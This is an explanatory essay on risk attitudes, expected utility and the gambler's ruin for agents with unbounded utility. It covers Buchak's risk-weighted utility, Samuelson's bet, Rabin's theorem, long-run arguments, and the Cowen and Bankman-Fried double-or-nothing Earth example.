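# Risk attitudes and ruin for agents with unbounded utility

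## What do utility, risk aversion and ruin mean?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choices will lead to. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility, which means giving each possible outcome a number, weighting it by the outcome's probability, and picking the option with the highest total. The rule does not limit how large these numbers can be, and an agent whose utility has no upper limit can accept a series of bets, each of them favourable, and lose everything with probability one. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether anything has gone wrong in such a case and, if so, what. Their arguments rely on a few tools from probability and economics, most of them older than the dispute.

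### Expected utility

For a gamble with outcomes x₁, …, xₙ and probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the expected utility is

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where u is the agent's utility function. In its entry on expected utility, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has the example of a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose the walker gives utility 10 to staying dry with free hands, 5 to carrying the umbrella and 0 to getting wet. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain and leaving it yields 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. Now change the numbers to 8, 4 and 2. The order of the outcomes is the same, but leaving the umbrella yields 4.4 against 4, and the advice flips. The gaps between utilities matter, then, as well as their order.

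Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change its choices, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature. This rescaling can't make an unbounded utility function bounded, so whether an agent's utility has an upper bound depends on its preferences, not on the units.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how utilities can be derived from preferences among lotteries. Their theorem, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* entry on rivals to expected utility (2022), assumes four conditions. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and its preferences do not run in a circle (transitivity). If it prefers A to B and B to C, it is indifferent between B and some mixture of A and C (continuity). Mixing two lotteries with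 the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change how the agent ranks them (independence). An agent that meets all four conditions chooses as if it maximised the expectation of some utility function, and only the zero and the unit of that function are arbitrary.

Such an agent is therefore never averse to risk in utility itself. By construction, it values a sure 5 units of utility and an even chance of 0 or 10 equally. Risk aversion always concerns some other quantity, such as money or lives.

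### Value and utility

"Value" refers to that other quantity, which is how good an outcome is, or how much of a resource it contains, apart from any attitude to risk. A rescue planner might think that saving 200 lives is exactly twice as good as saving 100, and still prefer saving 100 for certain to a coin toss between saving 200 and saving none. For this planner, value rises in proportion to the number of lives saved, while utility rises by less with each additional life.

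Disliking risk is easy to confuse with enjoying each additional unit of a good less, because both lead to the same choices. The companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two coffee drinkers. One cannot tolerate more than a single cup, while the other enjoys each of the first several cups equally but would give up a guaranteed minimum only for the chance of a very large gain. Both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two, and expected utility theory represents both with the same concave utility curve.

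Theorists have long disagreed about what the utility curve means. Daniel Bernoulli, the Swiss mathematician who proposed it in 1738, took it to show that each extra coin is worth less than the last. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, writing in 1952, took it to describe only choices under risk. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, argue that it reflects both the worth of money and the attitude to risk, and that theorists can separate the two in principle. They imagine a second good, a "yardstick", that the agent can trade against money when nothing is uncertain. These trades reveal a function f, the worth of money under certainty. Utility then has the form u(m) = g(f(m)), where g expresses the attitude to pure risk. They also assume that the amount of the yardstick does not affect how the agent ranks money gambles, so g can only be a straight line or an exponential curve. The yardstick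 is an idealisation, however, and choices among money gambles alone reveal only the combined function u.

### Measuring risk aversion

An agent is risk-averse in money if it prefers a sure amount to any gamble with that amount as its average. For an agent that maximises expected utility, this holds exactly when the utility function is concave, meaning each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The expected utility of a fair coin toss between two wealth levels is the height of the midpoint of the straight line joining their points on the utility curve. A concave curve lies above that line, so receiving the average for certain has more utility than the coin toss.

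The sure amount that an agent finds exactly as good as a gamble is the gamble's certainty equivalent. The shortfall from the gamble's average is the risk premium, or what the agent would pay to be rid of the risk. Pratt (1964), in *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, related this premium to the shape of the curve. The measures that now carry the names of Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt are

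absolute risk aversion: A(w) = −u″(w) / u′(w)

relative risk aversion: R(w) = w × A(w)

Here w is wealth, u′ is the slope of the utility function and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing by the slope removes the arbitrary unit of utility. *Another Type of Risk Aversion* (Zeckhauser and Keeler, 1970) describes Pratt's A(w) as a measure of local risk aversion. A small gamble with average zero and variance σ² lowers expected utility by about ½|u″(w)|σ², and paying a premium π to avoid it lowers utility by about u′(w)π. Setting the two equal gives π ≈ ½A(w)σ². The measure is local because the premium for a small risk depends on the utility function only at the agent's present wealth.

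A(w) applies to bets of a fixed amount of money, and R(w) applies to bets of a fixed share of wealth. If relative risk aversion falls as wealth rises, a richer agent demands a larger guaranteed fraction of its wealth to give up the same proportional gamble (proved in lecture notes from UC San Diego).

### The standard utility functions and their limits

The literature mostly uses two families of utility function. With constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), utility is w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ln w when γ = 1, where γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion. With constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), utility is (1 − e^(−aw))/a, where a is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. The table shows what one gamble is worth under each. An agent with 100 dollars wins or loses 50 dollars on a coin toss, and a is set at 0.01 so that the CARA agent and the agent with logarithmic utility start with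 the same absolute risk aversion.

| Utility function | A(w) | R(w) | Certainty equivalent of 50 or 150 | Upper limit? | Lower limit, for wealth above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: w | 0 | 0 | 100.00 | No | Yes |
| Square root: √w (CRRA, γ = ½) | 1/(2w) | ½ | 93.30 | No | Yes |
| Logarithm: ln w (CRRA, γ = 1) | 1/w | 1 | 86.60 | No | No |
| −1/w (CRRA, γ = 2) | 2/w | 2 | 75.00 | Yes | No |
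| CARA, a = 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01w | 87.99 | Yes | Yes |

The logarithmic and CARA agents pay similar premiums here, about 13 and 12 dollars. If each has 1,000 dollars and faces the same 50-dollar toss, the logarithmic agent's premium drops to 1.25 dollars, while the CARA agent's stays at 12.01. Bernoulli used this effect of wealth to explain why a rich man, but not a pauper, might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000. Under logarithmic utility, the purchase is worthwhile only for someone with a fortune above 49,500 ducats.

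The last two columns show that concave does not mean bounded. Every function in the table except the first is concave, yet the square root and the logarithm grow past any number if wealth is large enough. Suen (2009), in *Bounding the CRRA Utility Functions*, proves that a CRRA function has an upper limit only when γ exceeds one and a lower limit only when γ is below one, so that no member of the family has both. A function with both limits needs relative risk aversion that is low near zero wealth and high at great wealth. Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, link two-sided bounds to rising relative risk aversion for this reason. CARA fits the pattern, since its relative risk aversion is aw, which climbs steadily with wealth. (If debts can grow without end, CARA utility loses its lower limit.)

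An upper limit on utility caps how much any prize can be worth to an agent. Levy (2024) explains in *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1* that an agent without such a limit will give up any sure fortune for a tiny chance of a large enough prize. Suppose an agent must choose between 100 million dollars for certain and a gamble that has a one-in-a-million chance of paying a prize and otherwise leaves it with one dollar. Under square-root utility, the prize has to be about 10²⁰ dollars for the agent to gamble. Under logarithmic utility, it has to be a one followed by eight million zeros. Under −1/w or CARA utility, no prize is large enough. The CARA agent in the table would refuse any coin toss that put 70 dollars at risk, however large the prize and however rich it already was.

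Whether utility has a lower limit affects how an agent treats the risk of ruin. Logarithmic utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so an agent with this utility rejects any gamble that could leave it with nothing. An agent with square-root utility loses only a finite amount of utility at zero wealth, so it will stake everything if the odds are good enough.

Prizes of 10²⁰ dollars do not exist, and Levy suggests that this is why most economists tolerate unbounded utility functions. But agents still make odd choices when wealth is capped at 10¹⁵ dollars, roughly the world's total. With γ = ½, an agent would turn down a sure 100 billion dollars for a 1% chance of the world's wealth and a 99% chance of one dollar. With γ above 1.15, it would prefer a sure dollar to an even chance of one cent or the world's wealth. Levy concludes that γ must lie between 0.75 and 1.15. The evidence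 for that range is introspection, since nobody can run the experiment, and several of the published estimates that Levy lists fall outside it.

### The gambler's ruin

Ruin is a loss after which the agent can make no further bets or choices. In probability theory, it is an absorbing state, which a process cannot leave once it enters. In the classical model, a gambler starts with n units of money and bets one unit per round at even money, winning with probability p and losing with probability q = 1 − p. Play ends when the gambler has nothing or reaches a target of T units. Whelan (2025) gives the standard solution in *The Gambler's Ruin with Asymmetric Payoffs*, and the usual reference for it is William Feller's 1950 textbook.

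Write h(n) for the chance of ruin starting from n units. One round later the gambler has n + 1 or n − 1, so

h(n) = p·h(n+1) + q·h(n−1)

Since p and q add up to one, this rearranges to

h(n) − h(n+1) = (q/p) × [h(n−1) − h(n)]

Each extra unit of starting money therefore cuts the chance of ruin by q/p times as much as the unit before it did. The cuts form a geometric series, and together they must take the chance from 1, at zero units, down to 0, at the target. With r = q/p, summing the series gives

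h(n) = (rⁿ − r^T) / (1 − r^T)

for any game that is not exactly fair, and h(n) = 1 − n/T for a fair one. To find the chance of ever being ruined, let the target recede to infinity. If the game is fair or unfavourable, the chance of ruin goes to 1. If it is favourable, r is less than one, r^T vanishes, and what remains is rⁿ, or (q/p)ⁿ.

Suppose a gambler starts with 50 units and makes one-unit, even-money bets, winning 51% of them. Over unlimited play, the chance of ever being ruined is (0.49/0.51)⁵⁰, or about 13.5%. In the other 86.5% of cases, the fortune grows without limit. Most of the danger comes early, and the chance of ruin falls to about 0.03% if the fortune reaches 200 units.

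The chance of ruin depends heavily on the size of the stake. With half-unit bets the same gambler is 100 losses from zero instead of 50, and the chance of ruin falls to 1.8%. With five-unit bets it rises to 67%. (The Kelly fraction, the share of wealth to bet that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, is 2% here, which makes the opening stake one unit.) The chance of ruin also depends on the spread of the payoffs, even when the average gain stays the same. Whelan considers a gambler who stakes 1% of the initial fortune on each bet, at an expected return of 1%, and stops once the fortune has tripled. The chance of ruin is 13% at even money, 34% when a win pays twice the stake and 64% when it pays twenty times the stake.

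When the odds are against a gambler who is trying to reach a target, smaller stakes make ruin more likely. In *Paradoxes From Probability Theory*, Norton considers a roulette player who starts with 50 dollars and bets on red, hoping to reach 100. The probability of ruin is 0.9949 with one-dollar bets, compared with 0.53 for a single 50-dollar bet.

So favourable bets with small, fixed stakes need not end in ruin. For ruin to be certain under favourable odds, some further condition must hold, such as the agent betting all its wealth every round.

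### Two meanings of "state-dependent"

How much risk an agent accepts can vary with its circumstances, and the phrase "state-dependent" covers two quite different ways in which this happens.

Utility is state-dependent when the utility of money depends on the state of the world. In *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities*, Xie, Wu and Zou (2026) give the example of a person who assigns a different utility to a million dollars after a permanent injury than in good health. Such a person has a separate utility curve for each state. Suppose their utility is ln w when healthy and ½ ln w when injured. If they could buy insurance at a fair price, they would choose an amount that left them with half as much money when injured as when healthy. An agent with a single concave curve would buy full cover and have the same amount in both states. Xie and colleagues note that a risk-averse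 person can therefore turn down full insurance at a fair price.

A state-dependent risk attitude, by contrast, is a willingness to gamble that changes with the agent's own position, such as its distance from ruin. A single utility curve can produce it. The logarithmic agent above would pay up to 13.40 dollars to avoid a 50-dollar coin toss when it has 100 dollars, but only 1.25 dollars when it has 1,000. Its local risk attitude, meaning its willingness to gamble at its present position, changes even though its ranking of final outcomes stays the same.

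The options available after a gamble can also change an agent's local risk attitude. If the logarithmic agent with 100 dollars can swap a bad result for 80, the earlier toss between 50 and 150 becomes one between 80 and 150, with a certainty equivalent of 109.54. The agent would have paid to avoid the original toss, but it prefers this one to a sure 100. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) prove more generally that gaining an outside option makes a decision-maker's behaviour less risk-averse, and that a new outside option can explain any observed fall in risk aversion. Someone who sees only the agent's choices therefore cannot tell whether its tastes or its outside options have changed.

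## Does rationality require aversion to risk?

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions constrain how an agent's preferences fit together, but they don't determine the shape of its utility function. Suppose an agent can either take 100 dollars for certain or toss a fair coin for 200 dollars or nothing. If its utility is √m, where m is the number of dollars it ends up with, it values the toss the same as a sure 50 dollars, so it takes the 100. If its utility is m, it is indifferent. If its utility is m², it values the toss the same as a sure 141 dollars or so, and it gambles. All three agents satisfy the conditions, which therefore neither require nor forbid risk aversion about money or any other good. Anyone who thinks that a rational agent must avoid risk, or must ignore it, needs a further argument.

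### Aversion to risk in utility itself

Under expected utility theory, aversion to risk in utility itself is a contradiction, because utilities are derived from the agent's own choices between gambles. To measure the utility of a middling outcome, a theorist assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 10 to the best, then offers the agent a choice between the middling outcome for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. If the agent prefers the certain outcome until the chance of the best reaches 70%, the middling outcome has a utility of 7, which already reflects the agent's caution. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern, who described utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

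The philosopher Lara Buchak has a theory under which such an aversion makes sense. Risk-weighted expected utility, or REU, has three components, as Buchak (2017) explains in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*: utilities, probabilities and an attitude to risk. It starts from another way of writing expected utility, which *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) sets out. Order the possible utilities from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ. Count the worst as guaranteed, then add each possible improvement, weighted by the probability of doing at least that well:

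EU = u₁ + p₂(u₂ − u₁) + p₃(u₃ − u₂) + … + pₙ(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

Here pⱼ is the probability of getting uⱼ or better. Buchak applies a risk function r to each of these probabilities:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁)

The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the agent maximises expected utility. Buchak's usual example of a cautious agent has r(p) = p², so an improvement with a 50% chance counts for a quarter of its size.

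An agent who values every dollar equally is offered a coin toss that wins 200 dollars or loses 100. The expected utility is −100 + ½ × 300 = 50. With the risk function r(p) = p², the REU is −100 + ¼ × 300 = −25, so the agent refuses. If p is the chance that a gamble pays at least a given amount, p² is the chance that two independent plays both do. The agent therefore values a gamble at the average result of the worse of two plays.

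Buchak's main evidence against expected utility theory is a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* presents it with three outcomes: bad, OK and good. Many people prefer an OK outcome for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of OK, a 10% chance of good and a 1% chance of bad. The same people prefer a 10% chance of good to an 11% chance of OK, with a bad outcome otherwise. Under expected utility theory, no assignment of utilities fits both preferences, because the two choices differ only in what happens in the remaining 89% of cases, where the agent's decision makes no difference. REU fits both if, for example, the outcomes have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 and r(p) = p². The sure thing then scores 1 against 0.9901 for the gamble, and the 10% chance of good scores 0.02 against 0.0121 for the 11% chance of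 OK.

Buchak rejects two replies that a defender of the independence condition can give. One is that the pattern is irrational. The other redescribes the outcomes so that a bad result after turning down a sure thing counts as worse than an ordinary bad result.

### When every unit counts equally

Risk aversion about money is easy to explain, because most people get less from an extra thousand dollars the richer they are. This explanation doesn't apply to saving lives or curing people, because the thousandth person gains as much as the first. Zhao describes an outbreak that has infected 1,000 people. A risky response has an even chance of saving everyone or no one, while a safe response is sure to save 400. An agent that chooses the safe response saves 100 fewer people on average, and it can't justify this by claiming that each additional life matters less.

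Many people would choose the safe response anyway. Zhao complains that supporters of maximising expected value tend to assume their rule without arguing for it. But the intuition against the rule can change with how the choice is described. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that most people preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving 600, but most people chose the gamble when the same outcomes were described as numbers of deaths.

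A stronger argument for neutrality is based on each patient's own chances. If nobody knows which 400 people the safe response would save, each patient has a 40% chance of living under it and a 50% chance under the risky one. Every patient then has reason to prefer the risky response, however cautious they are. The argument fails if 400 particular patients already know that the safe response would save them. It also leaves out anything that might be especially bad about everyone dying together.

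Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, discusses the view that someone who chooses for other people should adopt their attitude to risk, or a cautious one if theirs is unknown. Even this view favours the risky response in the outbreak. Its supporters also argue that it makes preventing human extinction less desirable, because humanity's survival carries large risks of its own. In *Longtermism risk and extinction*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that a sufficiently risk-averse donor should fund groups that work to hasten extinction, and that donors who are not risk-averse should do the same. One reader, in a reply, accepts the first conclusion but rejects the second, arguing that a utilitarian who cares only about total happiness has no intrinsic reason to consider other people's attitudes to risk.

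Risk neutrality has uncomfortable consequences too. Zhao imagines a game-show contestant who has won 50,000 dollars for a charity and can stake it all on a million-dollar question, with a 10% chance of answering correctly. If each dollar does the same amount of good, a risk-neutral contestant plays, and nine times out of ten the charity gets nothing. An agent following the same rule would also accept the double-or-nothing bet on the Earth that the economist Tyler Cowen put to the entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried.

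### Agents that seek risk

An agent with a convex utility curve prefers a gamble to receiving its average payout for certain. If its utility is m², where m is its wealth, it will stake everything on a double-or-nothing bet whenever the chance of winning is above 25%. At 26%, the bet loses 48% of the stake on average, yet the agent takes it without being tricked or breaking any of the axioms.

A risk-seeking agent would need an odd reason for its preference, since each extra dollar would have to be worth more to it than the one before, at every level of wealth. This can be true over a short range, for instance for someone a few dollars short of a train fare, but it is hard to believe about money in general and harder still about lives. In the outbreak, an agent with utility m² for m survivors would give up a sure 400 survivors for a 30% chance of saving all 1,000. That choice would save 100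 fewer lives on average and cut each patient's chance of living from 40% to 30%. The patient's argument for neutrality therefore counts against seeking risk as much as against avoiding it.

REU agents can also seek risk, if r(p) is greater than p. Suppose r(p) = √p, every dollar counts equally, and a coin toss wins 100 dollars or loses 200. One toss has an REU of about 12, so the agent accepts it. A hundred tosses together have an REU of about −3,900. If the agent judges each toss separately as it comes, it will accept all hundred, even though it would pay thousands of dollars to avoid them as a package.

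### Samuelson's lunch bet

Risk-averse agents have the reverse problem with repeated bets. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson recalled offering colleagues at lunch a coin toss that would win them 200 dollars or lose them 100. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept a hundred such tosses. A hundred tosses win 5,000 dollars on average and lose money only about 0.04% of the time.

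Samuelson argued that no one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences, provided they would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth the series could bring them to. Suppose the colleague has played 99 tosses. Whatever he has won or lost, he would rather not play another, so he prefers 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

A CARA agent refuses a bet if the average of e^(−aX) is greater than one, where X is the amount won and a is the coefficient of absolute risk aversion. With a = 0.005, the average for a single toss is 1.0083. The tosses are independent, so their averages multiply, and a hundred tosses give about 2.29. The agent therefore considers the hundred tosses worse than one.

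In Samuelson's view, the colleague had misapplied the law of large numbers. The average gain per toss does settle down over a long series, but the spread of the total grows, from 150 dollars for one toss to 1,500 for a hundred. An insurance company does not make its owners safer by insuring more ships. It makes them safer by dividing the same ships among more owners. The colleague should have asked for a hundred tosses at a hundredth of the size. (Samuelson's separate dispute with supporters of the Kelly fraction also concerned the long run.)

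Samuelson noted an exception in a footnote. If the colleague would accept the toss once he was richer, and if heavy losses did not lower his utility without limit, a long series might be worth taking even though a single toss was not. Ross (1999) showed in *Adding Risks* that accepting long series of good bets can be consistent with expected utility theory. Zhao's statement of the condition is that utility must fall more slowly than any exponential as losses grow, so that U(x)e^(ax) approaches zero as x goes to minus infinity, for every positive a. CARA utility does not meet it.

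The result also depends on letting the agent go into unlimited debt. Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, looks at CRRA agents who take only bets they can cover. With γ = 1.5, the wealth an agent needs rises with the number of Samuelson's tosses, from 299 dollars to accept one to 338 for two and 446 for four. An agent with 10,001 dollars, just enough to cover a hundred losses, would accept the hundred tosses only if γ was below about 8.5. It would refuse a single toss only if γ was above 48, so no CRRA agent with that wealth would refuse one toss but accept a hundred, as the colleague did.

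### What refusing a small bet implies

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that refusing small bets commits an expected utility maximiser to refusing some extremely good large ones. For example, suppose an agent with a concave utility curve refuses Samuelson's toss at every level of wealth, and let L be the utility of the agent's last 100 dollars. Because the agent refuses the toss, its next 200 dollars can add at most L.

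The next 200 dollars add at most half as much utility. The agent would also refuse the toss at that higher wealth, so these 200 dollars are worth no more than the 100 dollars just below them. Because the curve is concave, those 100 dollars are worth at most half of the previous 200. Repeating this argument shows that all the money the agent could ever win adds no more than L + L/2 + L/4 + …, or 2L. Losing 200 dollars lowers utility by more than 2L, because losing the second hundred lowers it more than losing the first. The agent must therefore refuse an even chance of losing 200 dollars or winning a billion.

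Even milder refusals have this effect. Johanna Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, cites a result by Rabin and Richard Thaler that if an agent always refuses an even chance of losing 10 dollars or winning 11, it must also refuse any even chance of losing 100 dollars, whatever the prize.

Rabin's theorem rules out explaining a general dislike of small favourable bets by the curvature of utility over wealth, but it does not show that concave utility is absurd. An agent with logarithmic utility accepts Samuelson's toss whenever it has more than 200 dollars, so the theorem's premise does not hold for it, and it can still be cautious when a large share of its wealth is at stake. Whelan thinks loss aversion is the more likely explanation for the colleague's refusal. A loss-averse person judges a bet by its gains and losses relative to their current position, and gives the losses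 extra weight.

REU offers another way to refuse Samuelson's toss without refusing much better bets, provided the agent ignores its other risks. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, the agent refuses the toss but accepts any fifty-fifty bet whose prize is more than three times the possible loss. Safra and Segal (2008), in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, show that arguments like Rabin's apply to rivals of expected utility theory in general. They apply to REU once the agent takes its other risks into account.

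### A lifetime of bets

REU appears to justify the choices of Samuelson's colleague. With r(p) = p² and linear utility, one toss is worth −25 dollars and two are worth −12.50, but three are worth about 9 dollars and a hundred about 4,155. Thoma argues that this success undermines the theory, because nobody faces only one risky choice. For decades, people invest savings, take trains that may be late and try restaurants that may be bad. If later gambles change how good the present one is, a rational agent should count them, and so should try to choose as it would if it could see all its life's decisions at once.

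Thoma then adds a rule for acting over time that many critics of expected utility theory accept. A resolute agent picks the plan it likes best at the start and sticks to it, even if it would later prefer to deviate. As the number of gambles in the plan grows, the average REU of each gamble approaches its expected utility. A resolute REU agent with a long life ahead will therefore treat small gambles almost exactly as an expected utility maximiser would.

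If a supporter of REU lets agents choose how many decisions to consider together, the theory gives little guidance. Thoma imagines a commuter who can cycle or take an unreliable train, with the same utilities as in Samuelson's toss. REU favours cycling if the commuter plans two journeys at a time, and the train if they plan three.

Zhao makes a similar argument about moral choices, using a long series of independent decisions that need not be alike. Each decision is between a risky option and a safer one with lower expected value. The average total from always taking the risky option grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while its spread grows roughly with the square root of that number. If the series is long enough, everyone except the extraordinarily risk-averse prefers always taking the risky option. If health agencies faced a hundred independent outbreaks like the one above,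 always choosing the risky response would save fewer people overall than always choosing the safer one only about 1.8% of the time. An REU agent with r(p) = p² would prefer always choosing the risky response even in a series of eight.

This shows which policy an agent should prefer, but not yet what it should do today. Zhao offers two ways to get from the preferred policy to a present decision. The first is for the agent to be resolute, sticking to its policy throughout its life. The second covers everyone's decisions, and requires each agent to follow the rule that would be best if all agents followed it. A cautious official might object that their own choice has no effect on what other officials do. Zhao replies that the official would be claiming an unjustified exemption and failing to treat other agents as equals.

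Agents who accept evidential decision theory, and so judge an act by what it is evidence for, may not need this moral premise. In *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?*, Wilkinson argues that on plausible empirical assumptions their moral choices will always match those of someone who maximises expected value.

### How long is the long run?

In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson defends risk aversion against these arguments. He considers a donor with 50 dollars to spend on preventing blindness. Option A pays for surgery that cures one person for certain. Option B pays for lobbying that has a 1% chance of curing 101 people and otherwise cures nobody, so it cures 1.01 people on average. The table shows how different agents compare the two options for a single decision and for 10,000 independent ones, where v is the number of people cured.

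| How the agent evaluates cures | One decision: A against B | 10,000 decisions: A against B | Repetitions before B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 1 against 1.01 | 10,000 against 10,100 | None needed |
| Expected utility, √v | 1 against 0.10 | 100 against 100.37 | About 2,540 |
| Expected utility, ln(v + 1) | 0.69 against 0.05 | 9.210 against 9.215 | About 5,060 |
| REU, r(p) = p², linear utility | 1 against 0.01 | 10,000 against about 9,530 | About 320,000 |
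| Expected utility, 1 − e^(−v/100) | 0.0100 against 0.0064 | Both almost 1, with A ahead | B is never better |

The REU row differs from Wilkinson's figures. He values 10,000 repetitions of B at about 10,100 for this agent and has it switch to B after 11 repetitions, but the REU formula does not support either number. The correct figures help his case. B's advantage is a hundredth of a cure per decision, while the standard deviation of its result is about ten cures. Even after 10,000 decisions, there is a 49% chance that B will have cured fewer people than A.

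For r(p) = p² and a choice between a risky and a certain option, the number of repetitions needed is roughly (σ/d)²/π, where σ is the standard deviation of the risky option and d is its advantage in expected value. This comes to three for Samuelson's toss and eight for the outbreak. The number needed depends mostly on how large the advantage is compared with the standard deviation.

Wilkinson accepts that the long-run argument is partly right and gives a theorem that supports it. Suppose L has a higher expected value than M, and the agent's absolute risk aversion either always rises or always falls as value increases. Then, beyond some number of repetitions, the agent prefers repeating L to repeating M.

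Wilkinson's result is too broad as stated. An agent with the utility function x − e^(−x) has falling absolute risk aversion but, starting from zero, refuses every series of two or more tosses that each win 2 or lose 1. Wilkinson shows that a bad total is very unlikely, but does not check how fast its utility falls. A limit like the one in Zhao's account of Ross would exclude such cases. Wilkinson also proves a matching result for REU with any continuous risk function, and extends both results to a single choice followed by many other risky ones.

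He then lists cases that the theorems leave out. If two options have the same expected value, repetition never determines which is better. An agent with a concave utility curve prefers one sure cure to an even chance of two or none, and still prefers a thousand sure cures to a thousand such gambles. Repetition also leaves some risk attitudes unchanged. An agent with exponential utility, as in the last row of the table, is exactly as cautious after a thousand wins as before. And for any finite number of decisions, some agent is cautious enough to keep choosing the safe option.

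High stakes have the same effect on moderately cautious agents. Suppose an agent with utility √v expects to make 10,000 later choices, each with an even chance of curing two people or none. With that many choices ahead, the agent prefers B to A in a single decision. But if it must choose between curing a million people for certain and an even chance of curing 2.2 million, the later choices barely matter. The sure option has an expected utility of about 1,005, compared with about 793 for the gamble.

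Thoma thinks a theory that matches expected value for small gambles is no real alternative to it. Wilkinson replies that a moral theory matters most when the stakes are highest, as when leaders must decide whether to start a war. Zhao concedes that his argument does not cover a decision whose stakes far outweigh those of all the others.

This is a good answer to the charge that risk-averse theories make no practical difference, but it does not show that risk aversion is rational. It also has the drawback that a moderately cautious agent with a long plan will mostly act as if it were risk-neutral in small, frequent choices where the risky option has a clear advantage. Wilkinson replies that agents can have stronger risk attitudes, which would look extreme in an isolated choice but produce only mild caution over a lifetime.

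### An agent and its later selves

Much of the long-run argument relies on agents sticking to their plans. Stefánsson (2020), in *The Tragedy of the Risk Averse*, denies that a rational agent would. He supposes that Samuelson's colleague gets the offer once a day for a hundred days and learns each result before the next toss. On any given day, the colleague can hope and even intend to accept the later offers, but cannot make those choices in advance.

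On the last day, the colleague faces a single toss and refuses it. On the day before, he knows he will refuse the next day's toss, so he is again deciding about a single toss and refuses that too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so he refuses all hundred tosses even though he has thought about the whole series. His last self is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, although all would do better if everyone cooperated.

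Stefánsson holds that it can never be rational to choose against what one truly prefers at the time. He argues that anyone who recommends resoluteness to the colleague should also recommend it to strangers in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and few philosophers would. Zhao disagrees about how a person's selves at different times are related. He argues that thinking of oneself as a single agent over time requires letting long-term preferences govern passing ones, as people do when they exercise for their health.

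Thoma points out that the backward reasoning works only if the last day is known. If the colleague always thinks it likely enough that many more tosses will follow, the colleague can accept the bet even when simply predicting their own later choices. Wilkinson adds that when both options are risky, the risks an agent expects to take later can lead it to choose the option with the higher expected value early on, with its caution returning only towards the end of its life.

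None of this helps the colleague in Stefánsson's example, who knows when the offers stop and risks nothing by refusing. If he values gambles by REU with r(p) = p², he will turn down every toss, even though on the first morning he would have paid up to about $4,155 for a binding commitment to take them all.

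## How can a series of favourable bets lead to certain ruin?

Samuelson's colleague passes up thousands of dollars by refusing favourable bets one at a time, but an agent that accepts every favourable bet can fare much worse. A well-known example comes from Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), a podcast episode in which the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

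### Double or nothing with the Earth

Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges acts by the total happiness they produce, and said he felt strongly that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing.

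Bankman-Fried's main caveat was that the two Earths must not interact. If they shared a universe, people from the first might have colonised the second's territory anyway, so the copy would add less than a whole Earth's value. Cowen granted this and asked whether playing repeatedly wouldn't end in nonexistence. He was alluding to the St. Petersburg game, an old puzzle about a gamble with infinite expected value. Bankman-Fried replied that it might end in "an enormously valuable existence".

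Suppose that utility is the number of Earths. An agent that has N Earths and plays once more can expect 0.51 × 2N, or 1.02N. That is a 2% improvement whatever N is, so an agent with a reason to play the first round has the same reason to play every later one.

| Rounds played | Earths if the agent wins every round | Chance of survival, 0.51ⁿ | Expected number of Earths, 1.02ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
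| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% (1 in 840) | 1.22 |
| 100 | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 5.7 × 10⁻³⁰ | 7.24 |

After 100 rounds, the expected number of Earths has risen sevenfold, but all of it comes from a single outcome, a run of 100 wins. This expected number keeps growing because the prize for surviving doubles each round while the chance of surviving falls by slightly less than half. If play has no limit, the chance of surviving every round is zero, because the chance of surviving n rounds is 0.51ⁿ, which eventually drops below any positive number. On average, the loss comes in about the second round.

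In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly (1956) considered a gambler who can bet at even money with a better than even chance of winning each bet. Staking everything on each bet maximises the gambler's expected capital. Kelly remarked that this would be little comfort, because a gambler who carried on indefinitely would go broke with probability one.

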